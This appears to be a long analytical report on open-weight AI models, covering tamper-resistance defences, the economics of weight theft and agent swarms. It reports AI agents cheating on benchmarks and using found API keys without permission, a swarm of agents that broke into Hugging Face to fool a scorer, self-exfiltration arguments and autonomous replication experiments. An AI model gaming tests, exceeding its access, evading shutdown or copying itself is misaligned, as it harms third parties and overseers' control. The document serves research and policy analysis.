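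Other results for newer agents are similarly uneven. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol brought the 3-billion-weight model SmolLM3 to an average score of 36.5, compared with 44.8 for Hugging Face's own version. The agent's version was better at tool use (93.5% against 84%) but far worse at writing (13.6% against 49.2%).

The models in these tests are also tiny. K3 has 700 times as many weights as the largest of them, and training it would involve many linked machines, expensive mistakes and runs that last for days. OpenAI's figures on its staff's use of agents are a better guide to work at that scale. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

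OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring training runs, succeeding 79% of the time, but they launched runs without help only 35% of the time. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, they successfully built environments for training and testing models only 29% of the time. This weakness is important because reinforcement learning depends on good tasks and reliable scores.

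OpenAI warned that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in which jobs researchers chose to hand over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's post-training researchers credited people with all the ideas they named as being behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The agents mainly helped carry them out. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, more than the rent for an eight-chip machine running K3.

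Rank and colleagues also saw agents cheat. Some trained on the test questions, some submitted a finished model they had downloaded instead of training their own, and some found API keys and used them without permission to generate training data. The benchmark uses an AI judge to catch these agents and gives them the raw model's score. A downloader without such checks could end up with a model that looks much better than it is.

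### Defences against modification

Developers of open-weight models can't rely on monitoring or account bans, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Some defences leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, while others try to make the finished model hard to retrain.

The most promising results have come from filtering dangerous material out of the data before pre-training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about dual-use biology, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. The resulting models had much less knowledge of biological threats, with no loss of general ability. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning (further training designed to restore the missing ability) on 300 million tokens. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, says that filtering can be more than ten times as effective against this kind of training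 as defences added later. Filtering here took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

Later tests cast doubt on how long the protection lasts. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the 6.9-billion-weight *Deep Ignorance* models. They made a quick change to the filtered model that altered how fast it learned but not its answers. They then trained each model for 293 steps on multiple-choice biology questions.

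| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |

After the change, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one did. It was still six points behind on new questions, but each result is an average of three runs, and the runs varied by nearly that much. When the researchers made a change to the unfiltered model that slowed its learning, it did worse than the filtered model. They concluded that filtering may provide little or no resistance once this effect is taken into account. Three short runs per model may be too few to support that conclusion, but the result does weaken the case for treating the original figure of 10,000 steps as a guarantee.

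Rosati and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why a model that retains no information about a dangerous subject may still be unsafe. The speed of relearning depends on how the weights respond to training, which a measure of retained information doesn't capture. The researchers constructed a simple example that contained no information about its target and still learned it in a single step.

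Filtering has other gaps. Casper and colleagues note that a filtered model can still answer questions about biological threats if the user supplies a relevant textbook or paper in the prompt. How the filtering is done also matters. OpenAI cut some biology-related material in gpt-oss's pre-training data by about half, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model without this reduction.

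Hacking is harder to filter out than biology, because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming and defensive security. Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered the model's hacking score only modestly, and the company's test didn't measure how quickly someone else could train the missing skills back in.

Tamper-resistant training changes how a finished model responds to further training. Some methods simulate an attack during post-training and reward the model for keeping its protections. Their inventors often report that the protections survive thousands of steps of hostile training. Casper and colleagues found that even the best methods lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders tested them, and that the longer-lasting ones usually damaged the model's general knowledge and fluency. Hossain and colleagues found that the protections largely failed once attackers could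 try different settings.

Making a model resist more steps of fine-tuning may not deter attackers much. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attackers could have more trouble getting suitable training data, though it isn't clear how much of an obstacle this would be.

For this reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to test models under worst-case fine-tuning before they publish the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The tests should also cover the many other ways someone might alter a model. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Testing would not make a model harder to modify, but the developer would learn what a modified version could do before deciding whether to publish.

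Modular training would let a developer keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model, use that part in private and remove it before publishing the rest. There seems to be little public evidence of how well this works in large models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studies a related idea, suggests that a developer could filter the data first and then train the dual-use knowledge back into a private version fairly efficiently. Doing the same would still be quite expensive for an attacker. The experiments don't establish how an attacker with a state's resources would fare.

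If these defences improve, they could make theft more attractive. A developer that removed hacking or biology skills from its published model might keep a full version for trusted customers, and stealing that version would give an attacker abilities that no downloadable model has. The published model would be safer, but the developer would need to protect the private weights better than before.

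## What a thief gains over someone who downloads an open model

A stolen model gives its holder an advantage until someone publishes an open model that can do the same things. In late 2026 that would probably take months rather than years, and most attackers could get nearly as much from downloading an open model. Governments have more to gain, especially from a model that its developer hasn't released.

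### How long the advantage lasts

Start the clock on the day the developer finishes a model. The developer releases it i months later, and an open model matches it L months after the release. A thief who gets a working copy after d months is ahead of people who rely on open models for

W = L + i − d

months. Here L is the lag, i is the internal lead and d is the delay. The delay covers the break-in, the transfer, and the work of finding chips and writing software to run an unfamiliar design.

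| Case | Lag | Internal lead | Delay | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model, copied soon after completion | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7 months |
| Released model, with the copy working 5 months after release | 6 | 3 | 8 | 1 month |

In the released case, the delay is the three months before release plus the five months after it. If the formula gives zero or less, the thief would have done better to wait for the download.

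A six-month lag is near the middle of the estimates for 2026. The three-month internal lead fits what METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found at Anthropic that autumn. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Model 2 was still unreleased in early November, so its internal lead had passed three months.

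The two-month delay is a favorable assumption for the thief. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, rates a developer's security by whether it would stop an attacker from taking the weights in under two months, so the theft alone could take that long. Two more months spent getting the copy to run would cut the window from seven months to five. The window depends just as much on the lag. If the lag is four to eight months, the window is five to nine months for the unreleased model and at most three months for the released one.

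The advantage is shorter for work that the developer's safeguards allow. Customers can use the closed model for that work from its release, so the thief is ahead of them for only i − d months, which is one month in the unreleased case. The advantage lasts the full seven months for work that the safeguards block, such as writing exploits, and for users who can't risk the developer seeing their requests.

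### Reasons for and against stealing weights

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee briefly lists motives for theft and argues that a thief would struggle to make money by selling public access to the model. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. An unreleased model might be better value than anything on sale, but Banerjee expects that the developer would respond by releasing its own best model and undercutting the thief.

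Thieves would also learn little about how to build the next model, except perhaps if the developer had trained the stolen model on its own internal documents. They might then get research secrets by asking the model about them. A reader of the essay doubted that models know the methods behind their own training, and Banerjee also expects the gain to be small. Anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the secrets already.

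Banerjee sees four things that human thieves might do with the weights:

- remove the safeguards and misuse the model, for example for mass surveillance or weapons development
- sell it to another state
- use it before its release
- publish it out of conviction.

(A model might also copy itself out, which *Agent swarms built on open-weight models* discusses.)

Open models weaken some motives for theft more than others. Anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a stolen one helps only with tasks that the open one can't do. Banerjee doubts the resale value of stolen weights for much the same reason. Open models least weaken the motive to use a model before its release, because the thief gains both the time until release and the time open models then take to catch up.

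Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, says in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that newer models make stolen weights less valuable in competition between countries, but not to someone who wants to do something terrible. A model that can help with a catastrophic attack can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one.

Nevo is right about newer closed models, but a theft stops adding to the danger of a particular attack once an open model can help with that attack. Until then, the added danger is as great as on the day of the theft. In economic competition, the thief's advantage shrinks gradually instead.

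A thief could try to keep the advantage by stealing each new model as it appears. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, there would have been a new model to steal every month or two. But a developer that noticed the first theft would tighten its security, so Banerjee thinks a thief might get only one chance, though Banerjee would not be surprised if there were many.

### What each kind of attacker would gain

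| Attacker | What an open model already supplies | What the stolen model adds | What would make the theft pointless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state's AI programme | A model to build on and a research assistant | Faster research and a better teacher for its own models | Equally good models of its own, or too few chips |
| Intelligence or military service | Private use, and attacks on poorly defended networks | Attacks on well-defended targets | Existing ways in, or targets that fix their flaws first |
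| Criminal group | Help with crime that no developer can monitor | Richer and better-defended victims | Enough victims within an open model's reach |
| Seller | Nothing to sell, since anyone can download it | A product that few others have | No buyer before open models catch up |
| Activist | Strong models that anyone can use | A stronger model to publish | A comparable open release |

A Chinese state AI programme would start from a strong position, because the best open models are Chinese and it could draw on the companies that made them. According to US agencies cited in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), those companies already distil American models, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

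The agencies advise American developers to vary their answers, limit the depth of reasoning they show, and quietly send suspected distillers to weaker models. None of these measures would work on a stolen copy. Whoever held it could see the model's full reasoning and generate as much training data as their chips allowed. For a country with good AI companies, the stolen model might be more useful for training other models than for direct use, since those models would keep what they had learned.

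A state without such companies would gain less. In AI 2027, a fictional scenario from April 2025 about how AI might develop, Russian spies routinely steal research secrets, but Russia can make little use of them because it has no notable AI project. Such a state could still run a stolen model, and would use it much as an intelligence service would.

A seven-month lead over open models can be enough for an intelligence or military service because the results of an intrusion can last much longer. Nevo gives the example of the SolarWinds hack, which experts attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group reached 18,000 organisations through a software supplier and picked more than 200 for further attack, including several US government departments. By one estimate, it had about 14 months of undetected access. An agency that used a stolen model to break into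 a network could likewise still have access when an open model caught up.

Human operators controlled each of those 200 or so attacks by hand. A capable model could do some of that work and let an agency pursue many more of the organisations it had reached. Open models could already help against the weakly defended ones. The stolen model would help more against the others, because in July 2026 the leading closed models could write browser exploits that Kimi K3 couldn't.

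A stolen model might also help a thief read old data. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports a worry that foreign intelligence agencies are already collecting encrypted data to read once they have the technology. If a stolen model helped an agency find a weakness in the encryption, the agency could use that weakness to read everything it had collected. Switching to better encryption wouldn't protect messages the agency had already copied.

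Some models may have no open equivalent. The policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that developers will always have some weights worth protecting, such as those of models trained on very sensitive data. If an intelligence agency trained a model on its secret files, no public model would match it on those subjects, and a thief might also get some of the secrets.

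Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies which indicate that malicious actors and groups with state links are already using AI tools in cyber operations. A criminal group has to consider whether a better model would pay for itself. Dean, following RAND, assumes that a leading criminal group can devote up to $1 million, about ten experienced people and several months to an operation.

Suppose a criminal group spends $1 million on each attempt to steal a model's weights and succeeds one time in five. A working copy then costs $5 million on average, before the group rents any chips. If open models catch up in seven months, the group would have to earn over $700,000 a month more than it could with an open model to break even. If they catch up in one month, it would have to earn an extra $5 million in that month. Most groups would probably do better to spend the money on attacks with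 a downloaded model. Some large ransomware gangs could earn more than this, but they would face a much more determined investigation than usual.

A thief could sell the weights. Banerjee suggests that another country might pay more than $100 million for them. The price would fall quickly. If a buyer would pay $100 million for a seven-month lead over open models, and the value fell evenly, each month of negotiation would cost the seller about $14 million. After five months, the weights would be worth about $29 million.

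The seller could also sell another copy to someone else, and no buyer could be sure this wouldn't happen, which should lower the price further. Banerjee assumes that only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would buy, and some of those could steal the weights for themselves. A smaller country with chips and a particular enemy might be a more likely customer.

An activist who publishes the weights gives up any private advantage, so the window measures how much earlier everyone else gets the model rather than what the activist gains.

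### A stolen model that speeds up AI research

Banerjee's strongest example of an advantage from theft is an unreleased model that does AI research. He imagines that OpenAI has an internal model, GPT-8, that makes its research five times as fast. A rival country that stole GPT-8 could speed up its own research by the same factor, which would make it much easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader.

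Suppose that research goes s times as fast with the stolen model as it would with no AI help, and o times as fast with the best open model. Over a window of W months, the thief gains

G = W × (s − o)

months of progress, counted at the unassisted pace. For a window of seven months, a fivefold speed-up from GPT-8 and a speed-up of 1.5 from the open model, the gain is 24.5 months. That would be a good reason to steal the model.

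This number needs correcting before it is compared with real models, because some AI progress comes from using more computing power, which faster research doesn't speed up. If research accounts for half of progress, a fivefold research speed-up makes overall progress three times as fast, and a 1.5-fold speed-up makes it 1.25 times as fast. The gain is then 7 × (3 − 1.25), or about 12 months.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on how large the effect is in practice. METR's staff spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models' skill at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to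 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the extra speed to AI, but were unsure about that figure too.

If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Applying the same share to METR's low and high figures gives about 1.2 and 2.6 times. METR's figures already measure overall progress, so they don't need the correction for computing power.

Nobody seems to have measured how much an open model speeds up a leading developer's research. Open models in October 2026 were roughly as good as closed models from the spring, and METR thought that AI's contribution had grown over time. As a rough guide, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. A central guess of 1.3 for an open model seems reasonable, with a range of 1.1 to 1.5.

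| Case | Window | Speed with the stolen model | Speed with an open model | Progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, central guess | 1 month | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 months |
| Unreleased model, low guess | 7 months | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 months |
| Unreleased model, central guess | 7 months | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.5 months |
| Unreleased model, high guess | 7 months | 2.6 | 1.5 | 7.7 months |

A government that cares about the AI race would value a gain of three or four months. The gain also lasts, because the thief keeps the better methods and models after the seven-month window closes. But the theft only reduces how far the thief falls behind the developer. Suppose the two would work at the same pace without AI, and the developer works at twice that pace during the window. The developer makes 14 months of progress, while the thief makes 12.6 with the stolen model or 9.1 with the open one.

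The thief would gain on the developer if the developer slowed down. If the developer returned to its old pace for seven months, it would make seven months of progress while the thief made 12.6 months' worth. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow their work so that safety measures could catch up. A slowdown by American companies would make it more important to protect their weights.

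The central guess may be too high for several reasons. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's benchmark estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and was only 1.4 times when METR included every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to the benchmarks than other developers' models. The benchmarks also cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement.

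Besides the model, a thief would need good researchers and a lot of computing power, both of which Anthropic has. METR learned that Anthropic's models were helping the company's researchers rather than replacing them, so a thief without good researchers couldn't expect the same speed-up. If 500 researchers each used as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher, they would use about $250 million worth in seven months at list prices, and running it would take up chips that the thief could otherwise use to train models.

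Even very large gains for individuals may not speed up a whole company much. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR estimated that the company as a whole was moving about twice as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff answered quickly. Still, the AI 2027 scenario contains a similar gap. Its fictional company runs enough AI programmers to match 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times as fast, but its algorithms research is only four times as fast because writing code is only part of the work.

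However, the speed-up was probably still growing. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident and its view had changed several times. It also said that Anthropic had removed most of METR's most informative evidence from the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

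Dean points out that a lead in research speed can compound, because faster research produces better models, which speed up research further. The formula leaves out this effect. It may be small over seven months, since the thief would have time to train only one or two new models, but it would matter more for a thief who kept stealing. If internal models reached Banerjee's fivefold speed-up while open models stayed near 1.5, a single theft would gain the thief about a year of progress. Metr's figures for October 2026 are well short of that.

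### Secret models in the hands of states

In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei argued that public debate about open weights was missing the larger danger. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will get AI more powerful than any in the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. The danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the model. Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army, for drones, and its security ministry, for surveillance.

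Amodei also worries, though he ranks this danger second, that individuals will use powerful models in cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open weights may make this more likely. He argues that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would address neither danger, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing these crimes.

In his January 2026 essay, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses", perhaps 50 million of them, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He then asks what would happen if a dictator controlled it.

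Amodei's argument is about models that governments build, but it also applies to models they steal. He thinks distillation can bring China within a few months of the United States but can't make it equal. A theft could secretly make it equal at once. The other countries would not know they had lost their advantage, so they would have no reason to hurry their defences.

To gain a permanent lead, a government that stole a model would have to improve it faster than the original developer could, and the research figures suggest that this would be hard. The stolen copy would also fall behind quickly. A thief who took Model 2 in July would have been two models behind Anthropic by October.

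To keep up with leading labs, a thief would also need the methods used to build the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* explains that some critics of open AI in 2016 expected anyone with a leading model to be able to act as a leading lab. In practice, people can use a published model but can't improve on it as a leading lab can. The same should be true of most thieves.

Anthropic's behaviour suggests the methods are valuable. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap" for others to go faster. He also said the information was commercially sensitive, so safety wasn't the only reason for the cuts.

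This reply to Amodei is weakest for China, the country he worries about most. China has skilled developers who could improve a stolen model, and it could probably steal many of the methods too. Dean compares stealing methods, at a kilobyte of text a month, with stealing two terabytes of weights. Brundage accepts that developers can't protect most of their research secrets, but argues that the secrets are useful only with enough chips to apply them. He therefore thinks developers should concentrate on protecting the weights.

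A lack of computing power would limit a thief more for some uses than for others. If a stolen model needed as much hardware as K3, running 50 million agents would take about 57 million B300 chips, more than any thief could obtain. Amodei relies on this limit, since he considers restrictions on chip sales the most direct way to stop an authoritarian government from taking the lead. But an agency that wanted exploits for a few targets, or a research team that wanted a better assistant, could manage with far fewer chips.

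How much a stolen model adds to an open one also depends on the use. Surveilling a whole population means repeating simple tasks, such as sorting messages, an enormous number of times. An open model can probably do most of that already, and a smaller one would do it more cheaply. A stolen model would be more useful for breaking into a well-defended military network, where skill matters more than volume. Amodei's argument is therefore convincing about models in state hands generally, but a government would have reason to steal one mainly for espionage, cyberattacks and research.

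### When someone publishes the stolen weights

Publishing a stolen model ends the thief's advantage over everyone else, because it becomes the best model anyone can download. If an activist published the unreleased model as soon as the copy worked, everyone would have it seven months before an open equivalent became available. The thief's only remaining advantage would be whatever they had already done with it.

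A government that stole weights would have little reason to publish them, since that would give away its advantage. Banerjee thinks the diplomatic consequences of revealing the theft would also deter it. The developer could probably prove that the model was its own. Besides a watermark, Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, which the developer could then type into a suspect model to test it.

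A secret copy of stolen weights could become public by accident, or because someone betrayed its holder. The chance grows with each sale. If three groups each held a copy and each had an independent 2% chance of leaking it in any month, the chance of a leak within seven months would be about 35%.

If a thief published stolen weights, no one could undo it. The companies that defended open weights in July 2026, such as Microsoft (2026), want defenders to have models as good as the attackers', but publishing stolen weights would do less to achieve this. A hospital or software company would probably not run a model it knew was stolen, and reputable hosts would not sell access to it, but criminals would still be willing to use it.

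The developer could reduce the imbalance by quickly giving defenders access to the model through its own service. In software, that might let them find and fix many flaws before attackers used them. Amodei fears biology is different because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defences would take years to develop and distribute even if everything went well. If he is right, publishing a model with strong biological skills would be much more dangerous than a government keeping it secret.

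Open developers would also benefit from the publication. They could train their models on the stolen model's answers without needing fake accounts or risking bans, which would probably make the next open models better. Many people who couldn't afford the hardware for the stolen model could then run a smaller model trained on its answers.

The extra harm from a stolen model would normally end when an open model of the same ability appeared, unless open developers chose to limit some of their models' skills. Moonshot deliberately limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and other developers may do the same with biology. If all open developers limited these skills, and nobody managed to undo the limits, a stolen model with those skills could remain the most dangerous one available for years after its general abilities had become common.

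## Agent swarms built on open-weight models

An agent swarm is a group of AI agents that work at the same time and share information. In July 2026 a swarm of several hundred agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. The agents ran OpenAI's closed models on OpenAI's computers. Some researchers expect that a later swarm could leave its developer's computers and carry on with open-weight models, in which case securing the closed weights would not be enough to stop it. Tests on easy targets have shown several steps of this scenario. Nobody has shown a swarm that improves itself or keeps going for long while people try to shut it down.

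### Why copies of one model can share work

One installation of a model can run several agents at once, each with its own instructions and conversation. The agents have the same weights and therefore the same skills, so any of them can take any part of a job or continue from another's notes. Running twice as many agents takes about twice as many chips but no extra training.

The time saved depends on how well the work divides. Suppose a share s of a job has to happen one step after another, and N agents split the rest evenly. They finish faster than a single agent by a factor of

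1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N),

a formula known as Amdahl's law. If s is 10%, 32 agents finish about 8 times as fast as one agent, and 700 agents only about 10 times as fast. If s is 1%, the figures are 24 and 88. Searching a large program for flaws divides well, because agents can read different files. A single long break-in divides badly, since most steps depend on earlier ones.

A swarm saves time more than it saves money. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws per token as agents working separately. Anderson thinks coordination helps more in real attacks, where a swarm can do more before the defenders respond and the others can use one agent's discovery to decide what to look for.

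Copies with identical weights also share blind spots. If one misreads a piece of code, the others probably will too, so adding copies helps less than adding people with different training would. Similarly, Anderson argues that whatever makes one copy misbehave is likely to affect many at once.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. The experts who wrote the problems suspected that some were impossible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises OpenAI's own investigation and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Agents working on different problems found each other through an improvised message board. The outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents that used it and 70,000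 messages. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours of meeting, the agents had worked out how to produce answers to the test without solving the problems in the intended way, so they did not need Hugging Face for the answers. They expected the automatic scorer to reject these answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. One agent often assigned work to the others. The rest joined gradually, and the reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was curiosity about the scorer. Anderson adds that some agents justified continuing by noting that their peers were doing it.

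The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also got into some of OpenAI's internal systems. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the breach public. (*The time defenders have before open models catch up* covers Hugging Face's defence.)

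The incident is strong evidence that agents can organise themselves on a large scale without instructions. OpenAI attributes this partly to training agents to work under a coordinating agent, which seems to have taught them to defer to one another. The behaviour isn't limited to OpenAI's agents, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs. Anderson notes that OpenAI once cleared the message board without realising what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

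The attack is much weaker evidence about swarms that have left their developer. OpenAI started the agents, paid for their chips and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public models have. The agents never had to find money or hardware, and neither Forlini nor Axios reports that they copied OpenAI's weights. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators nevertheless called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

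### Kimi K3 and the Redis flaws

The best-known claim about a swarm built on an open-weight model also came in July 2026, when security researcher Chaofan Shou announced that 32 agents running on Kimi K3 had found an unknown flaw in Redis, a widely used database program, and written a working exploit for it in 27 minutes. IBTimes UK's *Kimi K3 Beat Claude at Coding, Now It's Allegedly Writing Zero-Day Exploits* reports that the agents worked from the program's source code and built their own testing tools. Shou later said that the same method had found 19 unknown flaws in 90 minutes.

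The agents probably did write a working exploit, but the flaws they demonstrably found were not new to Redis, and no public evidence supports the figure of 19. Redis published seven security releases on 23 July, after working exploits appeared, according to The Stack's *Redis ships seven security releases after Kimi PoC*. Four days later Means (2026), writing for Redis in *Security update*, said the published material showed three distinct flaws, all real but already reported privately to the company by other researchers. Redis had seen no technical details of the other 16.

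The task was also easier than the government's browser tests, in which K3 never completed an exploit. The main Redis exploit worked only for someone who could already log in to the database. A person chose the target and wrote the instructions, which allowed up to 64 sub-agents.

Even so, thirty-two agents working for 27 minutes use about 14 hours of agent time, which costs only about $160 to $360 at the rental prices in *The computing power needed to run a copy*. An attacker can already use a downloaded model to search published source code for flaws quickly and cheaply.

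### Using an open model in place of stolen weights

Self-exfiltration is hard for the same reasons that any weight theft is hard. A model acting through its agents would have to get terabytes of weights out of a guarded data centre and then find machines large enough to run them. But an agent with internet access could leave its weights behind, download an open model, and give that model its instructions and notes. A commenter on *Adaptive agentic worms are here* argues that this would be enough for an agent that cared more about spreading a message or goal than its own weights.

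The argument has four steps:

1. What an agent does depends on its instructions, notes and tools as well as its weights.
2. Open models can carry out many of the tasks that an agent would need to continue.
3. Anyone can download an open model without attracting attention.
4. So an agent could continue pursuing a goal outside its developer's control without stealing any weights.

Step 3 is clearly true. Step 2 depends on the task. Open models lag most in long, multistep operations, which a model would have to carry out to survive outside a developer's systems. Step 1 is the least certain, because nobody knows how well a goal in one model's instructions carries over when it is passed to a different model.

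An agent could also move without having a model's weights, by copying its instructions to a new account on a model that someone else hosts. The host could then close the account. As long as only a few companies' models can handle long operations, those companies can cut such agents off. That protection weakens as downloadable models get better at long tasks.

### Tests of autonomous replication

METR analysed this kind of threat in 2024 under the name "rogue replication". According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

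The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, from 2025, tests the necessary skills with 20 groups of tasks in four areas: getting resources, copying out weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups. That is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

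In the 11 task groups covered by AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. The tasks are simplified and AISI scores them separately, but a real attempt would have to succeed at every stage. If a model succeeded at each of four stages 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

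In 2026, Air and colleagues combined the stages by telling agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of an open-weight model there. The Qwen agents installed their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, a model with 122 billion weights. The last column leaves out runs in which the model refused.

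| Model running the agent | Model installed | Runs refused | Other runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
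| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the agents used different software and installed models of different sizes. Even so, each closed family improved greatly in less than a year. The Claude and GPT rows are also the most relevant evidence for the argument about open models, since they show closed models setting up an open one on a machine they have broken into. In some successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face when it could have copied them from the first machine. But the researchers had told the agents which model to install, so the results show only that the agents could do this, not what they would do if left to choose.

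Copies could also make further copies. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a single A100 chip, spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first prompt, and each copy gave the next one the same prompt. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

The targets were much easier to break into than real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no security software, and the researchers had left login details where an intruder could find them. They also gave the agent its target and made sure the machine had a suitable chip. Few publicly reachable servers have one, and Air and colleagues think that finding those an agent can break into is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

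A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that each copy reaches k suitable machines before someone shuts it down, and takes over each with probability q. On average it produces

R = k × q

new copies, and the swarm grows only if R is greater than 1. At the 33% success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, each copy would need to reach more than three suitable machines. In a version of the experiment where copies launched their successors unaided, two models succeeded about 6% of the time, and at that rate each copy would need about 17. Time would not be the limit, because one replication took 30 to 60 minutes. The number of suitable machines would be, and it falls for every copy at once when owners fix the flaw that the swarm relies on.

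AISI saw no models try to replicate without being told to. However, Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which over half the models tried when they controlled a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test, in which agents have to keep a service balanced across machines while an automatic process keeps removing parts of it. Making more copies is close to what both tasks call for, so an attempt may come from diligence more than from any drive to survive.

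### The retraining loop

A swarm that only copies an open model will never be better than that model. To improve, it would have to repeat a loop:

1. The agents attempt tasks.
2. A program or another model scores the attempts.
3. A training run uses the scores to produce a better successor.
4. The swarm replaces its old copies with the successor, and the loop starts again.

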